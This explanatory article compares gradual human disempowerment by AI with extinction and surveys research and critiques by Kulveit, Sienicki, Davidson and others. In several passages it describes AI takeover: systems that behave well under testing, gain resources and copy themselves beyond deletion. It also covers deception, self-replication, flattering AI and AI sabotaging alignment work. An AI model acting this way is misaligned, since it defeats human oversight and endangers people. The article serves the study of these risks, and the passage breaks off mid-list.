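# Could AI make humans irrelevant without rebelling, and how would that differ from extinction?

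## What human irrelevance means, and how it differs from extinction

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), human irrelevance means that neither the economy nor the state depends on people, because machines do nearly every job better and more cheaply. Unlike in extinction, people are still alive. Humans could become irrelevant without any AI system disobeying its makers.

In a hypothetical country some decades from now, people are healthy, well housed and at peace. They vote every four years and shop with a monthly payment from the state. What they buy is a tiny share of the country's output, most of which goes to power stations, chip plants and mines that serve other machines. AI systems draft the laws, audit the taxes, patrol the border and design their own replacements, and none has ever refused an order. Ministers sign the draft laws because nobody in the cabinet could improve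 them. If every citizen did nothing for a year, production would barely change and the state would lose neither revenue nor soldiers.

Economic irrelevance means that human work and spending no longer affect what the economy produces. It need not mean poverty, since people can still receive an income, like the monthly payment in this country. Political irrelevance means that governments can fund, staff and defend themselves without their citizens, so citizens' wishes no longer constrain them. Voters in this country still replace their ministers, but a government that ignored an election result would lose nothing it needs. Either kind of irrelevance could occur without the other. Courts and parties might keep a government answerable long after most paid work has gone, and a state with a robot army might ignore its citizens while they still had jobs.

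The path to such a country is usually called gradual disempowerment, which means that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, with no coordinated seizure of power. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and his co-authors coined the term in 2025. Kulveit says the process requires no "deliberate scheme or powergrab" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*). One of his co-authors, the Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud, writes in *Will AI make us obsolete?* (2025) that people might become obsolete as workers and decision-makers, and also as artists and friends. He thinks this will happen by default if AI and robotics keep improving.

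### Comfort, influence and control

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. People in the country with the monthly payment are relatively disempowered, and they have no way to insist that the payment continue.

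It is harder to say exactly what they have lost. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on "loss of control" seldom define control, and propose defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry, so power over things is not enough for control. They also hold that control comes at different levels and belongs to particular people. The citizens of the imagined country control what they eat and where they go on holiday, but they have lost control of where the country is heading.

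Chin and colleagues add that disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it. This is easy to miss because talk of losing power suggests that someone else has gained it. The imagined country may have only a great many systems, each doing its own job, and no ruler, human or machine, with a plan for the country.

### Three endpoints

Public debate tends to group together mass death, the fall of states, extinction and the loss of human control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints. Extinction means every human dies; a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. Irreversible civilisational collapse means people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, which need not resemble the present one. Permanent disempowerment means humanity loses meaningful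 influence over civilisation's course and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people survive and live well.

These can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. A claim of extinction requires especially strong evidence. Human populations live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so someone who argues that AI could wreck the world's institutions would still have to explain how everyone who is left would die.

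A claim that people are permanently disempowered requires evidence that they will never regain influence, as well as evidence that they have little now. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the amount of effective influence people have at a given time, on a notional scale from 0 to 1, and the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence. A country could score close to 0 on the first measure and still recover if its citizens kept some workable way of changing the rules or replacing the machines.

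The same authors write out the probabilities in a way that shows where irrelevance belongs. Let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about, and let C be an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The danger from AI could come from a disaster, such as a war, an engineered plague or a machine uprising, or from a slow slide into permanent disempowerment with no disaster along the way. Anyone who estimates the danger by counting only catastrophes assumes that the slow slide adds nothing to it, and should have to defend that assumption.

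### Two routes

AI takeover is the rebellion scenario, in which AI systems seize control against their makers' wishes. In the usual telling, a company trains a system that outperforms people at planning, research and persuasion, but training gives it an objective that the developers did not intend. Nearly any objective is easier to reach with more resources, continued operation and no interference, an idea that researchers call instrumental convergence. So the system behaves well under testing, gains access to money and machinery, copies itself to places where nobody can delete it, and acts openly only once people can no longer stop it. People then die because they might interfere or because the system puts their land and energy to another use, not because it hates them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom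 and Joseph Carlsmith among those who have written accounts of sudden takeover. Local television has also covered the scenario. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) reports that people in the AI industry say AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties relevant to humans losing control of AI, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which rates the quality and direction of the evidence rather than estimating a probability. Deception had the broadest support. The two studies of self-replication pointed in opposite directions, and no study scored highly on how well its results would carry over to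 real use. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The review also covers only AI that actively seeks power, not the gradual route.

That gradual route, or drift, needs competition, delegation and machines good enough to be worth delegating to, but no AI that acts against its makers. A firm hands its purchasing to an AI system because a rival has done so and cut its costs. A ministry does the same with benefit claims, then with drafting the rules that govern them. Each decision may be sensible on its own, as Sienicki and Sienicki allow, but their combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise goals. They describe a transfer of authority, then an erosion of human influence, then the loss of any realistic means of restoring it.

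Delegation alone does not complete that sequence. People delegate to pilots and accountants every day and keep the power to dismiss them. Anyone who argues that humans could drift into irrelevance therefore has to explain why they would lose that power. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that institutions that no longer need people lose their reason to preserve that power.

Two terms from AI safety research help distinguish the routes. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what some person or group wants, so the term is of little use without specifying whose wants are meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point in its glossary, which says the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as a user, a developer, a company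 or a state. Takeover is a failure of alignment with the developers, whereas drift could run its full course even if every system were perfectly aligned with its principal. The purchasing system would serve the firm and the drafting system would serve the ministry, but no system would have the citizens at large as its principal. Duvenaud defends this claim in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, recorded in August 2025.

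Drift fits awkwardly into official definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. No single machine in the imagined country would meet that definition, since each follows somebody's instructions. The same glossary has a separate entry for "passive loss of control", where broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance, and that entry fits the country much better.

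Both routes depend on AI that keeps getting better. How fast it improves depends partly on compute, the computing capacity available to run AI, which engineers often measure in operations per second (flops). More compute means more copies of a system at work, or faster ones. The speed also depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the classic version of this idea, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, an ultra-intelligent machine could design still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. By 1998, according to a New Statesman article (2023), Good had come to expect extinction because he thought international competition would keep anyone from preventing a machine takeover. Competition, the pressure behind drift, is thus part of his takeover story too.

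### Either route, any endpoint

How people lose control does not determine what condition they end up in, although people often assume that takeover leads to extinction and drift leads to comfortable irrelevance. The six cases below are illustrations and may not be equally likely.

| Where people end up | By takeover | By drift |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | AI systems kill everyone who might interfere with them | Machine industry outbids people for land, energy and food until nobody can live |
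| Alive but destitute | AI systems seize what they can use and leave survivors the remainder | Wages vanish, state support shrinks, and no government has a reason to restore it |
| Comfortable and powerless | AI systems take control and look after people as wards | The country with the monthly payment |

The middle row can fall under two categories in Sienicki and Sienicki's classification. Destitute people who could never rebuild a civilisation of their own have suffered irreversible collapse. If they have also lost all influence for good, they are permanently disempowered in the absolute sense as well.

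Writers on AI takeover recognise that it might leave people alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a study of how to respond when AI escapes control, notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not mean extinction and could mean the "complete marginalization of humanity". The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, describes three ways a takeover could disempower people, none of which requires anyone to die. AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by taking the key role in deciding humanity's future.

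The routes can also combine. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely course is a mixture in which people gradually lose their connection to state institutions, much of the military is automated, and then a coup or some unfamiliar kind of cartel government quickly finishes the process. It would be hard to say which route that world had taken, because gradual change would have removed the obstacles to seizing power, and humans might be the ones who seized it.

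### Most people or all people

In a coup by human beings, machines could make nearly everyone irrelevant while a small group, such as the owners of the largest AI companies or the heads of a few governments, still decided what the machines do. This possibility is easy to miss when people talk about "humanity" as a whole. Duvenaud suggests that governments might keep AI systems that do whatever officials ask, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions" that will not help to organise an effective protest. Those systems would be aligned, in the strict sense, with the government.

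Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment for humanity as a whole, and they acknowledge that their scale of influence does not specify how influence is distributed among people. Taken literally, their definition would not cover a world that a thousand people ran through obedient machines, since some humans would still control it. For the other eight billion, daily life might be the same as in a world that no human controlled. The one difference in their prospects is that the small group in control could still decide, or be pressured by rivals within it, to give some influence back.

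## The argument that institutions could stop needing people

The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on the idea that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people's work. If AI ends that dependence, institutions may stop serving people. Parts of the argument were more than 25 years old when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought it to a general audience in October 2026.

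### Forerunners

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) quoted a passage that had disturbed him. It was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for people to make. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide", even though people had not chosen to hand over power and the machines had not revolted. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in his reasoning. When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with robots, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually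 and people would get used to them, though getting used to each change could be how people become dependent.

Kaczynski did not explain what would stop people from settling at a safe level of dependence. Scott Alexander offered an economic explanation in a 2016 Slate Star Codex post, *Ascended Economy?*. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and other automated companies replace the human customers, using the batteries in lorries that carry raw materials between them. The economy keeps growing, but it no longer makes anything for people.

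Alexander doubted his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones to companies that sold to people, so he thought a closed loop of machines trading with machines could form only by accident. He also expected humans to remain the final owners behind every chain of shareholders. He worried more that errors would accumulate. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and a human customer, and each slightly misjudged what the next one needed, the mine could end up serving nobody. He did not expect any of this to happen because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive too abruptly for an economy to form around it.

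In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can easily measure, and so widens the gap between those goals and what people care about. A police force could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors could grow richer on paper while their advisers manipulated them into believing that they still influenced the world. Christiano thought there might be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. In the second half of the essay, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake, and military leaders may one day find that their orders have no effect.

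Christiano was describing what might happen if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend. The bolder 2025 argument is that people could lose their influence even if developers succeed. Christiano now worries about something much faster. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. At that speed, the world might never go through the gradual stages.

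### Six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, joined these ideas into one argument and extended it to culture and the state. They published a conference version that July under a blunter title, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
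2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and by supplying the labour and thought that the systems run on.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and outcomes may drift away from what they want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.
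5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several fail together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The first claim is that economies, cultures and states today broadly produce what people want. The degree to which they do so is called societal alignment. Few people would dispute the claim as a rough observation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks even this is generous. In his view institutions often serve people very badly, and people get by because modern economies produce so much that even terrible institutions are good enough.

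Kulveit and his co-authors focus mostly on the third claim. It rests on their assumption that AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. They explain why AI differs from earlier machines, but they do not try to show that it will get that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress and ignore the society in which it has to happen.

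### Explicit and implicit steering

People steer institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company to change something. They also steer institutions implicitly, without intending to, because institutions need human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues give coffee as an example. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas mostly want to earn a living, but together they get coffee to people who want it, without anyone having to campaign for it. Those people can pay because somebody needs their work too.

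Much explicit steering works only because of the implicit kind. A strike is a deliberate act, but it puts no pressure on an employer who can run the factory without the strikers. A boycott hurts a company only if the boycotters account for a good part of its sales. If institutions stop needing people, people could keep every right they have today but achieve less by using them.

Kulveit and his co-authors consider implicit steering the more important of the two, and say it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That also makes it hard to test. They write that societal alignment has been stable "only because" societies needed human participation, a much stronger claim than that participation helped. Habit, law and concern for others also keep institutions decent. For example, politicians in rich democracies court retired people, who no longer work. A defender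 of their claim could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that soldiers and officials have parents. Both explanations fit the facts because no society has yet managed without human workers, soldiers and officials, so the evidence has to come from partial cases, such as states that live on oil revenue.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and for more than a century roughly 60 per cent of output went to workers as pay, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite. The economy is mostly people making things for other people. Earlier machines didn't change this because they took over narrow tasks and made workers more productive at the rest. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. AI could do both, which would leave workers without more complex tasks to move on to. Kulveit and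 colleagues take this point from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

Competition would then push companies to switch to AI. A company whose managers review every purchase and investment will act more slowly than a rival that lets AI decide, and may go out of business as a result. A company with one good AI accountant can also run a thousand copies for the price of the computing, while each human accountant takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for their human staff, whereas in early 2025 the law imposed few comparable costs on AI.

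Human skills could start to decline before AI is good enough to replace them. A student who expects AI to translate legal contracts within ten years has little reason to spend five years learning to do it, and an agency that expects the same has little reason to train her. If enough students and agencies act on that expectation, good translators become scarce, and clients turn to AI partly for that reason.

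These arguments assume little more than that companies want to make money, and they are the best supported part of the case. They show that companies would replace workers once AI was good enough. They don't establish that people would also lose control over what the economy produces, because the companies have human owners who still want things. Alexander had the same doubt. Kulveit and colleagues reply that most people live on wages, so without unprecedented redistribution their spending would fall along with their pay. Those who still had money would increasingly let AI spend and invest it, at a speed and scale that nobody could supervise, and some AI systems might even come to own themselves.

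The last suggestion is speculation, but the argument depends on the one about supervision more than is clear from the six claims. Mowshowitz, who supports the argument, thinks it needs a seventh claim, that AI systems will increasingly act outside any owner's practical control because owners who insist on control will lose to those who do not. He raised the point because the economist Tyler Cowen had assumed that somebody would own and therefore control every AI. Critics such as Tom Davidson also begin their analysis with the people whose goals AI serves.

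If people did lose control of the economy, the change could look like a boom. They might live well on dividends or state payments while a growing share of output went into computing infrastructure for purposes that had nothing to do with them. Their disempowerment would become absolute if AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quotes, described the same competition for resources, but he thought governments could tax robot industries and support people comfortably "perhaps for a long while". Shortages might be uneven, with entertainment and AI companionship nearly free while anything that took much land or energy became a luxury.

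Kulveit and his co-authors compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison is vivid but proves nothing. It is also too optimistic in one respect, because farmers feed cattle for their meat and milk, whereas nobody in this economy would need anything from people.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. They treat ideas, practices and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Some spread by helping the people who hold them, and others by exploiting them, as parasites do. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. Useful ones, such as recipes or money, often spread because the communities that used them did well. The damage from harmful ones was limited, because a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it.

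AI could remove that limit. Once AI systems write stories, recommend them and learn from them, an idea could spread because it is easy for machines to process and pass on, regardless of how it affects people. An ideology hostile to human life would once have run out of followers, but machines might keep it in circulation. Cultural change could also speed up, leaving people far less time to learn about one hazard before another replaces it. They took decades to grow wary of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction.

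People would have good reasons to use AI in cultural life. Chatbots offer patience and affection that other people often cannot spare, and they can tutor or counsel at any hour. As more of cultural life came to involve AI, people who avoided it would miss out on more, until some activities were as hard to take part in without AI as a court case is to handle without a lawyer.

Sydney is the one case in which an idea has already spread partly through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, would then adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and his co-authors say that the harm was small and call this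 an early example of a cultural strain that machines help to sustain. The example is modest, because people did most of the spreading out of fascination with Sydney, and developers now usually modify their products to keep the character from appearing.

Human culture might flourish in the meantime. Kulveit and his co-authors compare its future to the present position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose communities have little influence over the states around them. The comparison shows that a culture can be lively but marginal, though not that machines would marginalise human culture, since the people who marginalised Indigenous cultures were settlers with aims of their own.

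The case about culture relies more on analogy than the case about the economy does, and the authors acknowledge a difficulty with it in a footnote. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI changes people's tastes and they are happy with the result, it is unclear by what standard culture has drifted away from them. The authors answer that one can still ask whether a culture is good for the people in it. This is reasonable, but it is a different test from whether people get what they want.

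The economy and culture could also drift away from human values while people keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes teams of people and AI that outcompete people working alone. The drift could happen if what these teams produce expresses different values from what people would have produced by themselves.

### The state

The historian Charles Tilly held that states became more inclusive because they depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues build on his argument and add that even autocrats have needed educated workers. They say this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations. They ask what would happen to taxes, security forces and the law if AI did the work instead of people.

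A government funded by taxes on its people's work needs them to be healthy, educated and employed. One funded by taxes on AI companies would have more reason to care about data centres and the power supply. This step rests mainly on an analogy with rentier states, which draw much of their income from oil or other resources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Mowshowitz doubts that taxation matters so much. He recalls the controversy over US presidential candidate Mitt Romney's remark that 47 per cent of Americans paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks governments heed people because of what they could do if ignored, including rebelling or not turning up for work. He finds physical revolt missing from the six claims, although Kulveit and his co-authors do discuss it when they write about the security forces.

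Soldiers and police officers have families among the public, so a government that treats the public badly enough risks a coup, or troops who stand aside while others overthrow it. Individuals can also refuse orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove both dangers, and AI surveillance might let the government stop protests before people gather. This step in the argument doesn't depend on evidence from oil states, because the mechanism is obvious. It does assume that the machines would obey whoever is in office. Legislators could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, but the government would have to enforce that requirement against itself.

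The law also depends on people, because judges and officials apply general rules to particular cases and can soften a rule that would do obvious harm. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, less of that discretion would remain, and the laws might become so complex that citizens would need their own AI to use them. Kulveit and his co-authors are extrapolating from software that drafts contracts and analyses legal documents. They expect elections to survive. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was.

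Governments would automate for much the same reasons as companies. A state that kept humans in charge of its defence or economic planning might fall behind its rivals, and AI administrators could work around the clock at lower cost. Governments would also gain control over their staff. An AI official that worked as intended would not take bribes, build a power base or resign on principle. But officials with convictions help restrain a government, so replacing them would also remove a safeguard.

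### Why one system might not rescue another

Societies already use some institutions to correct others. Governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments. If AI made the economy stop serving people, voters could ask the state to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this might fail for several reasons. One is that institutions' influence on each other can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to sway both politicians and public attitudes. Another is that the incentives to replace people affect every institution at once, so the institution meant to correct the others may be replacing people too.

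Their most original point is that a remedy can work and still leave people weaker, which they call shifting the burden. The table lists the steps in an example where wages disappear and the state responds by paying everyone an income.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| AI can do nearly every job better and more cheaply | Assumption |
| Companies replace almost all their workers, and wages vanish | Argument from competition |
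| The state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income | Assumption that voters still have enough influence to get this |
| Citizens depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on their work for its revenue | Follows from the steps before it |
| Citizens cannot strike or withhold taxes, and protest achieves little against automated police | Argument from what gives these actions their force |
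| The state stops heeding its citizens | Analogy with oil states |

The government's payment solves the economic problem, and people may live better than they ever did on wages. But they used to have both their work and their government as sources of security, and now they have only the government. The state has also gained power over them, because it can threaten to stop the money. Even without a threat, a citizen who might lose her income by offending the government has a reason to keep quiet.

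The argument then depends on its last step, and an analogy is weak support for that step. A government might keep heeding its citizens because the constitution requires it, or because its members believe in elections and want to be re-elected. Sienicki and Sienicki, who describe a similar route through delegation, say that dependence does not necessarily produce disempowerment. The example does show that the payment would depend on the vote and on the good faith of those in office, with none of the older forms of pressure behind them.

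*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI and argues that legislators must pass such taxes before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay raises the possibility of giving every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. With shares, people would depend less on each year's government budget, but they would still need the state's courts and police to protect their property.

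If people asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI media, they would give it power over what they read and hear. If they tried to keep the state in check by giving voters a more direct say, AI's influence on public opinion would have more effect on policy. Kulveit and his co-authors say only that such measures can backfire. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) goes further and states that attempts to regulate one system through another fail, because the same short-sightedness captures the system meant to correct the other. But governments did eventually restrict tobacco advertising, despite the industry's money. Those governments still depended on human voters, workers and officials, so the example doesn't show what an automated state would do, but it does count against the idea that correction always fails.

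Kulveit and his co-authors expect the loss of influence to be permanent, citing history. Past regimes have murdered and robbed their own people, but all of them relied on people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An automated state would not face that limit. This explains why people might no longer be able to regain influence through the collapse of a regime that neglects them, but it does not show that they could not regain it some other way, which the claim of permanence requires.

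### Remedies, but no plan

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They add that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. Their website prints both statements in bold. They do think that people can still intervene, and they sort the possible remedies into four groups:

- **Measuring the problem.** Statisticians could track AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, and count how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Political measures might include the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.
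- **Limiting AI's influence.** Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax AI revenues, with support from social norms against AI that answers to nobody.
- **Strengthening human influence.** The proposals include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed.
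- **Aligning whole systems.** Researchers would have to work out how a civilisation of people and machines could go on serving people, which the authors call "ecosystem alignment". It is a research programme that has barely begun.

The authors expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit or power companies and governments must give up to obey a limit, the more reason they have to get round it. A country that limited AI alone might keep its citizens influential but fall behind countries that did not, so the strongest economies could end up being those where people had the least influence. International coordination is therefore essential, but the pressure to abandon it would grow as AI improved.

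Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's diagnosis, and in places states it more strongly, but he is harsher about the remedies. He argues that measuring disempowerment does not show anyone what to do about it. He expects mandatory human oversight to become a formality, because overseers who know that the AI decides better than they do will approve what it proposes, and those who argue or slow things down will risk losing their jobs. Restrictions on AIs owning assets would also be weak, because an AI could pay people to hold the assets in their own names, and he expects many would accept.

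## The objection that AI would still serve goals people gave it

An AI system has only the purposes that people built into it or asked it to pursue. A firm's purchasing system buys what the firm wants, and a ministry's drafting system writes the law that the minister asked for. If every system does what its owner says, people still run the world even when AI does the work, just as a general can command a battle without firing a rifle. Obedient machines might even give people more control than they have ever had, because they could do many things that people want but cannot now get done.

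People may mean different things by this objection. Some mean that machines have no goals of their own, so power cannot pass to them. Others expect an aligned AI to warn its owners if they were about to lose power, and to help them keep it. The most careful critics say that humanity as a whole could lose control only if AI were misaligned. With aligned AI, they think, a few people would be taking power from everyone else.

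### Goals that nobody can change

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on AI systems having goals of their own. People can lose influence without anyone else gaining it, as in a traffic jam, where all the drivers control their own cars but still get home late.

It also matters whether people can still change a goal after they have set it. Suppose engineers build a system in 2030 to keep electricity cheap, and in 2060 it is about to flood a valley that most people by then value more than cheap electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki define human influence as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. By that definition, people in 2060 could have lost their influence even though the system was still serving a goal that people had given it.

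### Advisers that tell the truth

If AI is honest and does what its owner wants, the owner can ask it whether she is about to lose control. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, relied on this idea in a comment on the post where Kulveit and colleagues presented their paper. He doubts that their scenario is plausible if developers can align each system with its designers' intentions while giving up little money, speed or performance. Researchers call this sacrifice the alignment tax.

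Greenblatt's argument relies on shareholders, directors and officials wanting to keep their own power. It does not assume that people will be public-spirited or cooperate. Even if they let AI run everything, they could ask it whether a plan would leave them powerless and, if so, choose a different one.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued both sides in the same discussion. He found Greenblatt's reasoning attractive, but he also suspected a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies foolish preferences will not make anyone wiser. For example, a mine owner might tell his AI to keep the company growing and not to trouble him with doubts about the future. The AI could obey, and he could still lose the company within twenty years. His unhappiness would not prove that the AI had disobeyed him, because he wanted incompatible things and it gave him the one he asked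 for. Developers could train AI to favour whatever a person would want on reflection, but Byrnes saw three difficulties with this: the people deciding how to train and use the AI may not be wise either, it is philosophically hard to work out what people would want on reflection, and a machine designed to make people wiser is manipulating them, so they are not really in control.

Another participant, borrowing an argument from Paul Christiano, thought the damage would be limited. Suppose misaligned AI holds 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining future influence, while humans hold 99 per cent and spend a tenth of that. The AI's share of the spending is 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent. Humans lose some influence because they spend a smaller share of their resources on gaining it, but they lose it only once and keep the rest. In the same way, people who ignore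 good advice might lose their influence while people who follow it keep theirs. If only one person in a hundred listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold without disappearing.

Good advice can also make people less likely to check it. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only talk gains control as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and the system's own answers drive that rate. So even if a developer confirms before launch that no single answer can do much harm, the amount of harm an answer can do will change with use. Losing the habit of checking may be harmless if the adviser is aligned, but a user who has stopped checking will struggle to tell an aligned adviser from a nearly aligned one.

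Some AI advisers might also be unable to help. One commenter imagined an honest AI telling a citizen that she was losing influence and that only sweeping government reform would stop this. The AI would then explain that it cannot advise her on how to achieve that reform, because overseers aligned with the government are watching it, and offer her mental health tips.

### Davidson's critique

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how AI could help people stage coups, makes the most careful form of the objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes after a couple of days' reading. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. He can imagine all of humanity losing power even if developers have solved alignment, but he guesses this is ten times less likely than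 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson starts with the people at the top, who would still own capital and receive income from it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps a few dozen people control them. If alignment works, each of these people can have a truthful superintelligent assistant. Davidson finds it hard to picture how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would then end up powerless. They would know what was coming, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. Because they would deal with each other repeatedly, each could punish the others for breaking it. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates fought for resources, and take charge of the resources afterwards.

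Davidson also denies that handing decisions to AI is necessarily a loss. He argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI that was aligned and more capable. Because the process is gradual, he expects people to understand it better as it unfolds and to respond then, with AI's help. This last point is weaker than the others because it assumes that people will still be able to respond once the evidence is clear, which Kulveit and his co-authors doubt.

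Davidson accepts much of the argument about ordinary citizens. He agrees that states would have less reason to look after people whose work they did not need, and he finds the account much more convincing as a description of how most people lose power while owners and leaders keep theirs. Nobody would have to plan this, because the elite could let markets and competition run their course.

AI could fall between obedience and power-seeking, not trying to take over but not quite serving people either. Davidson regards this as the most distinctive form of gradual disempowerment, but he doubts it would last. He argues that companies would set millions of fast AI researchers to work on alignment for years. Those researchers would fix the problem if they were aligned enough, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI takeover.

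He then tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, with hundreds more adapting their models for particular markets. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the belief that an AI's preferences deserve a share of resources. Eventually nobody can compete without AI systems that take more than 99 per cent of the value they create. Rival countries cannot agree to stop, because no country can verify another's AI without inspecting its code and training data, and none will show those to an AI it has not verified itself.

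Davidson also wrote a version in which developers have solved alignment. In it, companies could make truthful AI but sell flattering AI instead, then persuade themselves that it is truthful, until even their own executives have nobody to warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, which might make it truthful elsewhere, and because companies have good reasons to keep a truthful model for their own use.

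### Conditions for keeping control

Fabien Roger, also a safety researcher, reached a similar view in a comment on the post by Kulveit and colleagues. He listed three conditions that he thinks hold today and will probably continue to hold:

- Developers who want to can prevent their AI systems from lying flagrantly or tampering with measurements.
- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, until it is fairly confident that they share human values.
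- No government comes to think that a war with a real chance of destroying humanity might be worth fighting.

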